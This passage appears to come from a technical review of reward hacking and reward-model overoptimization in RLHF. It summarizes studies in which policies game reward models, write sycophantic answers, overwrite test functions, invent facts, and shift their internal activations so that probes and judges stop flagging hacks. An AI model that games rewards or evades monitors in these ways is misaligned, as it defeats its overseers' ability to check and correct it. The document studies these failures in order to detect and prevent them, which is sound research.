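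This means training is unlikely to find some failures. If the base model writes a joint failure once in 10,000 responses, it would appear about 26 times in 256,000 samples even if training did not change its frequency, and training could reinforce it each time. A failure with a probability of one in a billion has only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of appearing, unless milder versions of it also earn extra reward and lead the policy to it. A search with gradients could find that failure directly. A detector that fails a gradient attack may therefore still work during a short training run but fail during a longer one.

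A policy can raise its penalized reward by giving better answers, so it may exploit few errors while real improvements are easy to find. But it can also use any error that raises the score, and attackers do much better when they are less particular about the error. On the adversarially trained classifier, attacks from random noise succeeded 87.9% of the time when the target class was random, but only 7.1% of the time when it was the class the classifier rated least likely.

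The clearest advantage of reward learning over the image setting, where researchers usually attacked a finished detector, is that the developer can respond to failures. But the developer has to notice them first, which requires gold labels or an independently built evaluator. Adding these failures to the detector's training data may also protect against related ones, as the results with 5,000 attacked outliers suggest. The retrained detector then needs to be tested with a new adaptive attack, because a search against the new version may find different failures.

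## Searching for joint failures and retraining on them

A developer can attack a reward model before the main training run and use the results to repair it. The developer trains a separate policy, the attacker, to write responses that the reward model overrates. After confirming that these responses are bad, the developer adds them to the preference data as rejected responses and retrains the reward model. The developer then trains a new attacker against the retrained model and repeats the cycle until the attacks stop working.

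Confirming that the responses are bad is the hard part. An attacker that learns only from high scores will often write good responses, and adding them as rejected examples teaches the reward model to penalize good responses. Human raters could check every response, but that would be slow and expensive. Adv-RM, the method Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, uses a second reward model instead.

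### How Adv-RM uses a second reward model

Let $r_1$ be the score from the reward model under attack (the target) and $r_2$ the score from the second model, both scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The attacker starts from the base model, and reinforcement learning maximizes

$$r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y) \quad\text{whenever}\quad r_1(x,y) > T(x),$$

where $T(x)$ is the target's average score for the base model's responses to the prompt. Responses below this threshold get a reward lower than any response above it.

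Bukharin and colleagues tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$. Such a large weight on the second model's score matters because two models can give a good response different positive scores. Suppose one response scores 5 on the target model and 1 on the second, and another scores 1 and −2. The unweighted difference is larger for the first response (4 against 3), although both models score it positively. With $\lambda = 10$, the attacker's rewards are −5 and 21, so it learns to write the other response, which the second model scores as bad.

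A filter then keeps a response only if it passes the threshold and its value of $r_1 - \lambda r_2$ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the base model's average. With $\lambda = 10$, that value depends mostly on the second model's score. If the two models' scores correlate at 0.8 on ordinary responses, a response that scores 1 on the target passes only if it scores below −1.7 on the second model.

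Each remaining response becomes the rejected half of a new pair. The preferred half is a response from the base model with an above-average target score, so the pairs need no human labels. The researchers added about 1,000 pairs per round and retrained the reward model from scratch. Adding more than that made the final policy worse, probably because the attacks were too similar and the reward model overfitted to them. The researchers stopped after two rounds, when the attack no longer succeeded.

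### What the attacks found and what retraining achieved

A synthetic experiment tested Adv-RM with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. An attack counted as successful if the target reward model scored it above another response and the gold model scored it below that response. A stricter test required an above-average target score and a gold reward more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. On prompts outside the attacker's training set, Adv-RM's attacks passed both tests every time. On training prompts, they passed the ordinary test 99% of the time and the strict one 93% of the time. Responses from a policy trained against the target for three times too long passed the strict test at most 3% of the time.

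The strict success rate on training prompts fell from 93% to 73% without the filter, to 16% with equal weights on the two models, and to zero without the threshold.

The team also attacked three leading reward models. Four people and two language models judged whether each attack was worse than the response it outscored.

| Target | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
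| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Bukharin and colleagues summarize these results as success rates above 80%, which slightly overstates the human result on the last model. The exploits differed between models. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long text with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model to text without punctuation.

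If a developer had used Llama 405B to confirm the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model, they would have discarded most of the failures that people recognized. Both models come from the Llama family, so they may share some errors.

Retraining made the reward model much harder to exploit. In the experiment with real preference data, policies trained against it kept improving on the base model for two to three times as many steps as under ordinary RLHF. In the synthetic experiment, though, the best gold reward during training rose only slightly. Retraining therefore mainly reduces the damage from stopping too late, and a developer who already stops at the right time may gain little.

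*ARES* (2026) repairs a policy and its reward model together. The repair barely changed the reward model's scores on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. The overall score rose from 83.3% to 84.0%, and the chat score fell from 98.0% to 97.9%.

Each round of Adv-RM takes 192 A100 GPU-hours to train the attacker and 32 to retrain the reward model. Together that is 224 GPU-hours, as much as an ordinary RLHF run, so adding two rounds triples the total compute to 672 GPU-hours.

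### Whether disagreement predicts quality

Bukharin and colleagues also measured how well disagreement between two reward models predicts the gold reward. On ordinary responses from the base model, the correlation was −0.05, so disagreement explained about 0.3% of the variance in the gold reward. On the attacker's responses, the correlation was −0.70, and disagreement explained about half the variance.

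They conclude that penalizing uncertainty directly may add noise to training. Suppose two ordinary responses have rewards of 2.0 and 1.9 and uncertainties of 0.5 and 0.3. A penalty with a weight of 1 reverses their order, although the difference in uncertainty is almost no evidence about which is better. One alternative is to penalize only the excess over some threshold $s_0$:

$$\hat r - \lambda\max(0,\, s - s_0).$$

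If $s_0$ is the 97.5th percentile of uncertainty among the base model's responses, nearly all ordinary responses receive no penalty. Earlier ensemble results give some support for leaving these responses unpenalized, since the conservative rules used by Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. did little better than a plain average in best-of-n. However, the threshold also lets the policy raise its uncertainty as far as $s_0$ without penalty.

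But the correlation of −0.05 is weaker evidence against small penalties than it looks, because a penalty has to predict the reward model's error, not quality. In the shrinkage model described earlier, the noise in a score is uncorrelated with the gold reward, yet correcting for it still helps. A developer should therefore check whether disagreement predicts reward error among high-scoring responses before ignoring small differences.

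The correlation of −0.70 also depends on how the attacker was trained. The target scored the attacker's responses about the same as ordinary ones, so among the attacker's responses, greater disagreement mostly meant a lower score from the second model. The correlation therefore shows that the second model, which was trained on the gold reward model's labels, was often right about these responses. When the two models disagree on ordinary responses, either could be wrong.

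### Why this search misses joint failures

Suppose both reward models give a worthless response a score of 3. With $\lambda = 10$, the attacker's reward for it is −27, compared with 21 for the response that scored 1 and −2. Training therefore steers the attacker away from errors that both models share. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss responses that all the reward models overrate.

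Adv-RM still helps a developer who trains against a single reward model, because the policy could exploit any of the errors Adv-RM finds. It helps less if the developer already penalizes disagreement between the same two models. In the table of four invented responses at the start, Adv-RM would find the bad, flagged response but miss the bad, unflagged one, which wins under the penalty.

A search for joint failures needs to maximize the penalized reward, $\hat r - \lambda s$, over responses that an independent source has shown to be bad. Tasks with checkable answers provide such a source. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write solutions to grade-school math problems in either a helpful or a "sneaky" role. A program checked the final answers against the known ones. In the sneaky role, any wrong solution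 earned more reward than any correct one, and wrong solutions earned more when a smaller model, the verifier, rated them more convincing. After each round, the researchers retrained the verifier on solutions from all previous rounds, and it became harder to fool.

This search doesn't depend on disagreement, so it can find a wrong solution that every available reward model would accept. A developer could use the same design to test a penalty by replacing the verifier's score with the penalized reward. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) gives the attacker the correct answer, so it can make sure its solution is wrong without first solving the problem.

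For open-ended tasks, the evidence has to come mainly from people. Raters can label the attacker's responses with the highest penalized rewards, and the developer can then train the attacker further on those labels. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that retraining on updated feedback reduces overoptimization, with diminishing gains. But in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, people working under time limits became less accurate at judging the sneaky solutions as those solutions improved. Raters therefore need enough time, and reference answers where possible.

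Another approach generates responses that are almost certain to be bad. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) train a policy on reversed preferences, so it tends to write responses people would reject. As it writes, they select whichever of its likely next tokens the reward model scores highest. They do this for the 5% of training pairs they expect to influence the reward model most, and add the responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly to the training data. This needs no second reward model, but the labels are reliable only if the reversed policy's responses really are bad, and the researchers suggest adding human checks.

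*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a top-ranked reward model scored optimized gibberish above GPT-5's answers at least 97.6% of the time, though random gibberish scored low. A search limited to readable text would miss these failures. A policy with a KL penalty is unlikely to reach them, so they matter most when the limit on optimization is loose.

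### Training an attacker and a detector together

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) come closer to searching for joint failures in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. Their attacker, the Hacker, gets a higher reward when a frozen reward model scores its response highly and when a detector, the Auditor, classifies the response as genuine. The Auditor takes the reward model's last hidden layer as input, and the researchers keep retraining it on the Hacker's responses. They then use it to lower the reward for suspicious responses in the main run.

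They still need to decide which of the Hacker's responses are exploits. For each prompt, the preference data contain a preferred and a rejected response. The researchers compute

$$S = (1 - C)\,G,$$

where $G$ is the amount by which the Hacker's reward exceeds the preferred response's, divided by the reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses. $C$ is the cosine similarity between two directions in the hidden layer, one from the rejected response to the preferred one and the other from the rejected response to the Hacker's. If the rejected, preferred and Hacker's responses score 1, 2 and 4, then $G$ is 2. With $C = 0.2$, $S$ is 1.6 and the response looks like an exploit. With $C = 0.95$, $S$ is only 0.1.

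This rule can mislabel a response that is better than the preferred one in an unusual way. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that it can also miss an exploit that resembles the preferred response in the hidden layer. But on their three tasks, detectors trained on these labels did about as well as those trained on labels from task-specific checks.

The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy is the share of cases in which the model gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed. Code gaming means exploiting visible tests instead of solving the problem.

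| Method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Response length (tokens) | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor during training | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% |

Retraining on the Hacker's responses reduced exploitation more than Adv-RM did, and using the Auditor reduced it further without the same loss of helpfulness. Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's weaker results to biases that its two reward models share through their training data. This explanation fits how Adv-RM works, but they didn't measure the shared bias directly.

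The Auditor's accuracy is harder to judge because the reported figures conflict. Beigi and colleagues report that it wrongly flags 4% to 7% of genuine responses and misses 5% to 9% of exploits, with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.84. The AUC is the probability that the detector rates a random exploit as more suspicious than a random genuine response. Those error rates would imply an AUC of at least 0.85, so the two sets of figures must come from different test responses, and the error rates were probably measured on easier ones.

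Auditors transferred well between sycophancy and length, but transfer to or from code gaming gave an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance, so a developer should run a separate search for each kind of task. The whole procedure took about 72 hours on eight A40 GPUs.

Robustness also transfers unevenly between methods of attack. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model against several kinds of attack at once, then tested whether editing rejected responses could make them outscore the preferred ones. Attacks with simple typos and word changes, which the training included, succeeded 63% of the time, down from 93%. Attacks that swapped in plausible words suggested by another language model, which the training did not include, still succeeded 97% of the time, down from 99%,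 although they needed more edits.

The retrained reward models still helped in RLHF. In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter policy, a language-model judge preferred the policy trained with the more robust reward model in about 46% of comparisons and the policy trained with the ordinary one in 39% to 43%.

### What a failed search shows

When an attacker stops succeeding, the reward model may have become robust, or the search may have become stuck. Tamber and colleagues found that reward models look much safer when the search tries fewer edits. The image-detector attacks described earlier showed the same problem.

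The clearest evidence comes from Go. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) put KataGo, a superhuman Go program, through nine rounds of attack and retraining. The final version usually beat every attacker from the earlier rounds. The researchers then trained a new attacker, which won 81% of its games against that version with less than 5% of the computation used to train it. The attacker won less often when KataGo searched more moves ahead.

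In three of the nine rounds, the attacker did relatively poorly against the version it was trained to beat, which could have been mistaken for a successful defense. The attacker from the last round beat all of those versions, so Tseng and colleagues think the weaker attackers had become stuck. Adv-RM might have stopped after two rounds for a similar reason.

Retraining can still make attacks require more compute. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) found that further training restored an attacker's success against a repaired version of KataGo, but the attacker needed more compute for each gain in win rate. That may be enough for reward learning, where the reward model has to withstand one training run of limited length.

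A search that finds no joint failures is evidence about the main run only if it optimizes at least as strongly as that run does. It should cover at least as many training steps, allow at least as much KL divergence, and target the same penalized reward. Beigi and colleagues argue that their Auditor can stay frozen in the main run because it has already faced a stronger adversary. But their Hacker had a KL coefficient of 0.1, compared with 0.05 for the main policy, so the main policy may have been able to move further from the base model than the Hacker did.

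Repeating the search from different starting points guards against a single attacker getting stuck, but many searches must fail before success can be considered unlikely. If three independent searches fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance that another search of the same kind would succeed is 63%. After ten failed searches, the limit is still 26%. Ten attackers that each used as much compute as Adv-RM's would take 1,920 GPU-hours, more than eight ordinary RLHF runs.

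## Putting a detector's output into the reward during training

Once a detector's score is part of the reward, training shifts the policy toward responses that increase the reward minus the penalty. The detector accuracy the developer measured before training may therefore soon stop applying.

The most direct evidence comes from detectors of reward hacking, which is when a policy earns reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. These detectors don't measure novelty or uncertainty, but the evidence is still relevant to penalties based on either. The policy receives only the final reward, so it gains from a lower detector score whatever the detector is meant to measure. The failure rates may differ, though, because a hacking detector targets a narrower set of responses.

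### Penalizing or dropping flagged responses

A graded penalty lowers each response's reward in proportion to the detector's score. A thresholded penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of every response that scores above a cutoff. Screening drops those responses from the update instead.

A hypothetical group of four answers to one coding problem shows the difference. An answer that passes the tests gets a reward of 3.5, and one that runs but fails them gets 0.5. The penalty weight is 3 and the cutoff is 0.5. The last three columns give each answer's GRPO advantage, calculated as its reward minus the group mean, without dividing by the standard deviation.

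| Answer | Reward | Detector score | Graded | Thresholded | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.5 | 0.1 | +2.33 | +2.25 | +2.00 |
| Wrong, low score | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.68 | −0.75 | −1.00 |
| Wrong, higher score | 0.5 | 0.4 | −1.58 | −0.75 | −1.00 |
| Hack | 3.5 | 0.9 | −0.08 | −0.75 | 0 |

The graded penalty teaches the policy to prefer one wrong answer to the other, although neither is a hack, so it gives the policy the most information about the detector. The thresholded penalty treats the two wrong answers alike and discourages the hack. Screening avoids reinforcing the hack but doesn't discourage it. Most of the uncertainty and novelty penalties in earlier sections are graded. Subtracting only the excess over a threshold, as suggested earlier for uncertainty, would hide small differences in the detector's score from the policy.

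One variant of screening, in *Drop the Act* (2026), filters out reasoning that a probe judges to be for show. It counts a flagged response as zero when computing the group mean, then gives that response zero advantage. In the example, this would raise the correct answer's advantage from 2.00 to 2.38. *GEOALIGN* (2026) describes another variant, PF-PPO, which drops responses with middling rewards on the grounds that these are often the least reliable. PF-PPO thus screens by reward uncertainty, but it keeps the highest-scoring responses, which cause the damage in overoptimization.

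### The argument that reward plus detector is a new reward

A skeptic can argue that adding a detector only replaces one imperfect reward with another. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) gives a definition from Skalse and colleagues that makes the argument precise. A proxy reward is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] < \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\hat r] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u] > \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[u],$$

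where $u$ is the gold reward. The definition applies to any proxy, including $\hat r - \lambda s$. The table of four invented responses at the start meets it, because always writing the bad and unflagged response earns a higher penalized reward than always writing the good and familiar one, but a lower gold reward.

The argument correctly describes what an unlimited optimizer would do. But the definition only requires that the two policies exist, and a training run may never get from one to the other. Whether it does should depend on whether the detector's errors follow a pattern the policy can learn, and on how much information the reward carries about that pattern.

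### Three environments with a loophole

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, varied both. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, in three environments:

- **Coding.** The policy solves programming problems, but it can also pass by replacing the function that runs the tests.
- **Medical chat.** An answer that matches a physician's earns full reward. A wrong answer that agrees with the patient's own mistaken suggestion earns half, which encourages sycophancy.
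- **Biographies.** The reward counts detail twice as heavily as accuracy, so the policy can gain by inventing facts.

No one prompted or fine-tuned the policy to exploit these loopholes. The researchers ran each setting with ten random seeds, using 256 responses per step for 400 steps, or 200 steps for biographies. They counted a coding run as hacked if hacks outnumbered correct answers or if it showed "degeneration", meaning the share of correct answers fell below half the base model's rate.

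The experiments used two kinds of detector. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations, trained on examples of related behavior on other tasks. The other was a language model judge, Qwen3 235B, given a general description of reward hacking. The standard penalty equaled the reward for a correct answer and applied only when the detector's score crossed a threshold.

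On coding responses collected before training, the probe was 76% accurate and the judge was 86% accurate, but the policy still hacked in most runs. The policy trained against the judge solved slightly more test problems than the base model, and the one trained against the probe solved slightly fewer. Both did far worse than a policy trained without the loophole.

Accuracy before training also did not distinguish good judges from bad ones. Qwen3 235B scored 85.7% and GLM 5.1 scored 85.2%, but policies trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B. GLM 5.1's accuracy fell less as the policy changed.

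### Random errors and systematic errors

Wong and colleagues then simulated detectors by randomly flipping a fraction of the true labels. Simulated detectors with 90% and 70% accuracy suppressed hacking and preserved performance as well as or better than real detectors of equal or higher accuracy.

A short calculation shows why random errors do less harm. If the simulated detector has accuracy $a$, it flags a hack with probability $a$ and any other response with probability $1-a$. The average penalty is

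$$\lambda(1-a) + \lambda(2a-1)h,$$

where $h$ is 1 for a hack and 0 otherwise. The first term is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect which response earns more. On average, the detector acts like a perfect one with a smaller weight, which is 80% of $\lambda$ at 90% accuracy, 40% at 70% accuracy and zero at 50%. The policy can lower its expected penalty only by hacking less. Against a detector that consistently misses certain hacks, the policy can also lower it by writing more of those.

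The researchers compare the expected rewards for hacking and for attempting the task. A successful hack earns 3.5 if the detector misses it and 0.5 if the detector catches it. With 90% accuracy, that averages

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8.$$

The policy solved about 35% of problems when hacking began to spread, so an honest attempt earned about

$$0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25.$$

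The last term is based on the assumption that the detector wrongly penalizes 10% of all honest attempts. The paper's figure of 1.25 fits this assumption, although the paper mentions penalties only on correct attempts. Penalizing only those would give about 1.45, and honest attempts would still earn more.

The same calculation gives different answers for other detectors and solve rates:

| Hacks caught | Honest attempts flagged | Solve rate | Reward for hacking | Reward for attempting |
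|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 35% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 10% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 70% | 30% | 35% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 10% | 35% | 2.00 | 1.25 |

At the base model's solve rate of about 20%, hacking and honest work get the same reward, so early training gives the policy no clear incentive to avoid the hack. This fits another of the paper's results, in which all runs without a detector hacked on the standard problems, but only 60% did on a set where the base model could solve 49%.

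In the last row, the detector catches 90% of hacks at the start, so hacking earns less expected reward than not hacking. Hacking earns more again once the policy has moved toward hacks that the detector catches only half the time. This drop in the catch rate couldn't happen if the detector's errors were random.

Average rewards can still be misleading, because GRPO compares answers to the same prompt. On a problem the policy can't solve, an honest attempt earns at most 0.5, so a hack that earns 0.8 on average scores higher. *Steering RL Training* (2025), an earlier post by the same team, describes a run with a simulated 90% detector that failed this way. Raising the penalty from 3 to 4 would lower the average reward for hacking to −0.1, but it would also reduce the reward for any honest answer the detector flags.

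Systematic errors can occasionally help. In the earlier post, training with a probe that was 80% accurate during training resulted in 0% hacking across three seeds, while training with a simulated detector that was 90% accurate resulted in an average of 15%. The team suggests that the probe may have been flagging behavior that leads to hacking, which would make some of its false alarms useful. However, that probe was trained on examples of the loophole itself, unlike the main probe in the newer study, and three seeds are few for results that vary this much.

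Using several detectors doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. In three runs against the Qwen3 judge, its accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%.

### Weak penalties and dominant penalties

Wong and colleagues measured how much the detector contributed to the training signal by dividing the average size of the penalty by the average of the other rewards over the first 20 steps, before hacking emerged. They then varied the form of the penalty, its weight and the detector's cutoff.

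Weak penalties did not suppress hacking. When the penalty weight was low, or the cutoff was so strict that the detector rarely fired, the policy learned the hack without having to evade the detector. This follows from the arithmetic above, since a hack that the detector catches 90% of the time still earns 2.15 if the penalty is 1.5 instead of 3, while an honest attempt earns 1.40. Configurations in which the detector supplied a larger share of the signal tended to have fewer hacked runs (correlation −0.65).

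When the penalty dominated, the policy learned to lower the detector's score. To measure this, the researchers gave the probe the same text twice, once with the base model's activations and once with the trained policy's. A lower score with the policy's activations means the policy's internal processing has changed in a way that hides hacks from the probe. This drift grew with the penalty's share of the signal, though the correlation was weak (−0.24).

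At the strongest graded setting, where the penalty's weight was twice the reward for a correct answer, 40% of runs degenerated. In those runs, the policy wrote only wrong answers that the probe didn't flag. The average penalty at that weight was close to the value of a correct answer, so solving the problem made little difference to the reward. Over the whole study, 12 of 670 training runs degenerated.

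A detector can also get worse during a run that looks successful. One run with a sensitive probe produced no hacks, but the penalty still trained the policy to lower the probe's score. By the end of the run, the probe caught only 48% of known hacks, down from 89%, so it would have missed about half of any hacking that started later.

Screening gives the policy less to learn from. It eliminated the drift when used with probes, although in some runs the policy still hacked in ways the probe had missed from the start. Screening with judges brought no benefit. In the earlier post, policies trained with screening solved about 2 percentage points more problems than those trained with penalties at the same detector accuracy, but hacking emerged more often.

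Even screening with perfect labels failed in four of ten seeds. The labels covered only successful hacks, so failed attempts and correct answers that also included an attempted hack stayed in the training data. Both became more common, and successful hacks increased with them. A developer who uses screening should therefore flag every attempted hack, whether or not it succeeds.

Screening out too many responses causes a different failure. In one run from the earlier post, the detector dropped more than half the responses, so the few hacks it missed made up most of each update.

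### A detector that held up under a heavy penalty

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to recognize attempted cheating, whether or not it worked. The detector reads Qwen3-8B's activations as the model writes code. They trained it on the same model's work on similar problems. The reward was 1 for passing the visible tests, minus a weight times the detector's score, which ranges from 0 to 1. The table shows one series of runs over 120 steps.

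| Penalty weight | Cheating among passing answers | Honest passes per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

With a weight of 1 or less, a hack that the detector catches can still earn at least as much as an honest failure. At a weight of 10, honest passes more than tripled and the policy didn't collapse, even though the penalty was five times larger relative to the task reward than in Wong and colleagues' runs that degenerated. This is probably because the detector separated cheating from honest work almost perfectly, so honest answers incurred little penalty. A large weight makes the detector dominate the reward only if ordinary responses also get high detector scores.

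Jiang and colleagues applied much weaker optimization, however. They used at most 2,880 attempts (eight per step for up to 360 steps), compared with about 102,000 responses in each coding run by Wong and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues' prompt also told the policy to pass the tests by any means, so cheating was common from the start. They say that targeted attacks on the detector remain untested.

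Weak optimization was still enough to defeat a worse detector, a classifier based on word frequencies. Its AUC on the policy's passing answers fell from 0.96 to 0.14 by step 240 (0.5 is chance), and 46% of passing answers were cheating again. The activation-based detector, which that run did not use as a penalty, still flagged 96% of those cheating answers.

These results narrow the scope of the "new reward" argument. The word-frequency penalty behaved as the argument implies, but the activation-based penalty survived the optimization the researchers applied. The argument gives no reason to expect that penalty to survive a much longer run.

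### What better designs achieved

Wong and colleagues applied their findings to medical chat and biographies. They lowered the detector's cutoff to catch more hacks, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and used a more capable judge. For probes, they replaced the penalty with screening.

| Environment | Detector | Change in hacking, basic design | Change in hacking, improved design |
|---|---|---|---|
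| Medical chat | Probe | None | −22.4 points |
| Medical chat | Judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biographies | Probe | None | −9 points |
| Biographies | Judge | None | −86.2 points |

The changes are relative to training with the loophole and no detector. In medical chat, both improved designs reduced sycophancy to the level of training without the loophole. The probe version lowered performance by 1.2 points, and the judge version did not lower it.

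The two probes had similar accuracy on test data, with an AUC of 0.65 for sycophancy and 0.68 for invented facts. The sycophancy probe worked with a cutoff that caught 75% of hacks and also flagged 48% of other responses. The invented-facts probe caught 68% of invented biographies in test data, but only about 30% of those that appeared during training.

Even with the hack suppressed, the policy learned less than it could have. The verifier marked 23% of the claims in the base model's biographies as supported, and 11% after training with no detector. The figure was 32% after training with the improved judge and 49% after training on a reward without the loophole.

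The researchers conclude that no method fully removed hacking without affecting performance, though this seems inconsistent with their medical judge result. They tested one small model, and larger models may adapt in more sophisticated ways. Their loopholes were known in advance and explicitly labeled, whereas hacks in deployed systems are likely to be more varied. The researchers also acknowledge that better detectors than theirs may exist.

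Several of their cutoffs relied on labeled examples of the hack from the same task. A developer using an uncertainty or novelty penalty usually has no such examples at the start, and would need gold labels on high-scoring responses to choose a cutoff the same way.

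## Setting a limit on how hard the policy optimizes

Because a detector can lose accuracy during a run, developers also limit the optimization itself. They can sample fewer responses in best-of-n, stop training early, penalize or cap the KL divergence, or restrict how much more common any single response can become. Every limit also prevents some real improvement, so it helps to know roughly where the gold reward peaks.

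### Where the gold reward peaks

Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward follows simple curves when they plot it against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. Measured as a gain over the base model, the curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning are

$$R_{\text{bon}} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the initial rise, and $\beta$, which is not the KL coefficient, sets how strongly overoptimization pulls the reward back down. Both have different values for the two methods. Setting the derivatives to zero gives peaks at

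$$d_{\text{bon}} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad d_{\text{RL}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the best-of-n gain peaks at $d = 2.5$, or 6.25 nats. Solving $\log n - (n-1)/n = 6.25$ gives $n$ of about 1,400. The gain there is 1.25, compared with 1.18 at 100 draws and 1.16 at 60,000. The curve is so flat near its peak that a developer who stops at 100 draws gets 94% of the maximum gain with a fourteenth of the compute.

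The peak for reinforcement learning is harder to locate. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$ it is at 20 nats, but lowering $\beta$ by 10% moves it to 35. This curve is also flat near its peak, so training to 35 nats when the peak is at 20 loses only about 5% of the gain.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 draws, then tested its prediction on up to 60,000 draws. The reinforcement learning formula must be wrong near the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

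Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the policy could optimize further against them before the gold reward fell. More preference data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. A developer might therefore find the peak with a small policy and reuse the limit for a larger one, although the evidence comes from only two policy sizes.

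A KL limit found with best-of-n does not carry over to reinforcement learning, which moves much further from the base model for the same gain in reward. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Some of that movement may affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward. When they compared the two methods at equal proxy reward instead of equal KL divergence, the gold rewards were more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

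### A KL penalty compared with early stopping

In the same experiments, a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably raise the gold reward. Policies trained with different penalties followed the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, and a larger penalty only made the policy settle at a lower divergence. A developer could therefore get the same gold reward by training without a penalty and stopping at that divergence.

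Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. PPO also discourages large steps away from the recent policy, which slows the drift from the base model even without an explicit KL penalty.

The choice between early stopping and a penalty is partly practical. Early stopping requires someone to choose a checkpoint, while a penalty can keep the policy from drifting further if a run lasts longer than planned. Developers can also adjust the penalty's coefficient during training to keep the KL divergence near a target.

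Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons can move the peak. If a developer splits the distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages with a new reward model for each, the reinforcement learning formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta d\log k$. In the example with a peak at 20 nats, two stages would raise the gain from 1.8 to 3.0. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same across stages and that the stage distances sum to $d$. Gao and colleagues did not test these assumptions.

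### How far the preference data can take the policy

Gao and colleagues found no equally clean formula for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget. In their model, gold rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. The gain $\Delta$ of any policy then satisfies

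$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Both limits work like picking the best of several normal draws. The best of $m$ draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean, and a policy with a budget of $K$ nats can do about as well as the best of $e^K$ draws. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so on average the policy can't beat the best of those $2pM$.

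With 100,000 comparisons and a $p$ of 1%, the logarithm is 7.6. Ten times as many comparisons raise it to 9.9, which raises the bound on the gain by only 14%. Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget of about $\log(pM)$.

That recommendation is better read as a ceiling on the optimization budget than as an estimate of where the gold reward peaks. The construction used to show that a policy can come close to the bound has a reward model whose score is the posterior mean of the gold reward. Optimizing a correct posterior mean harder never lowers the expected gold reward, so in this construction a budget above the ceiling does no harm but adds nothing. Errors in a real reward model can make the gold reward fall before the policy reaches the ceiling. It's also unclear how a developer would measure $p$.

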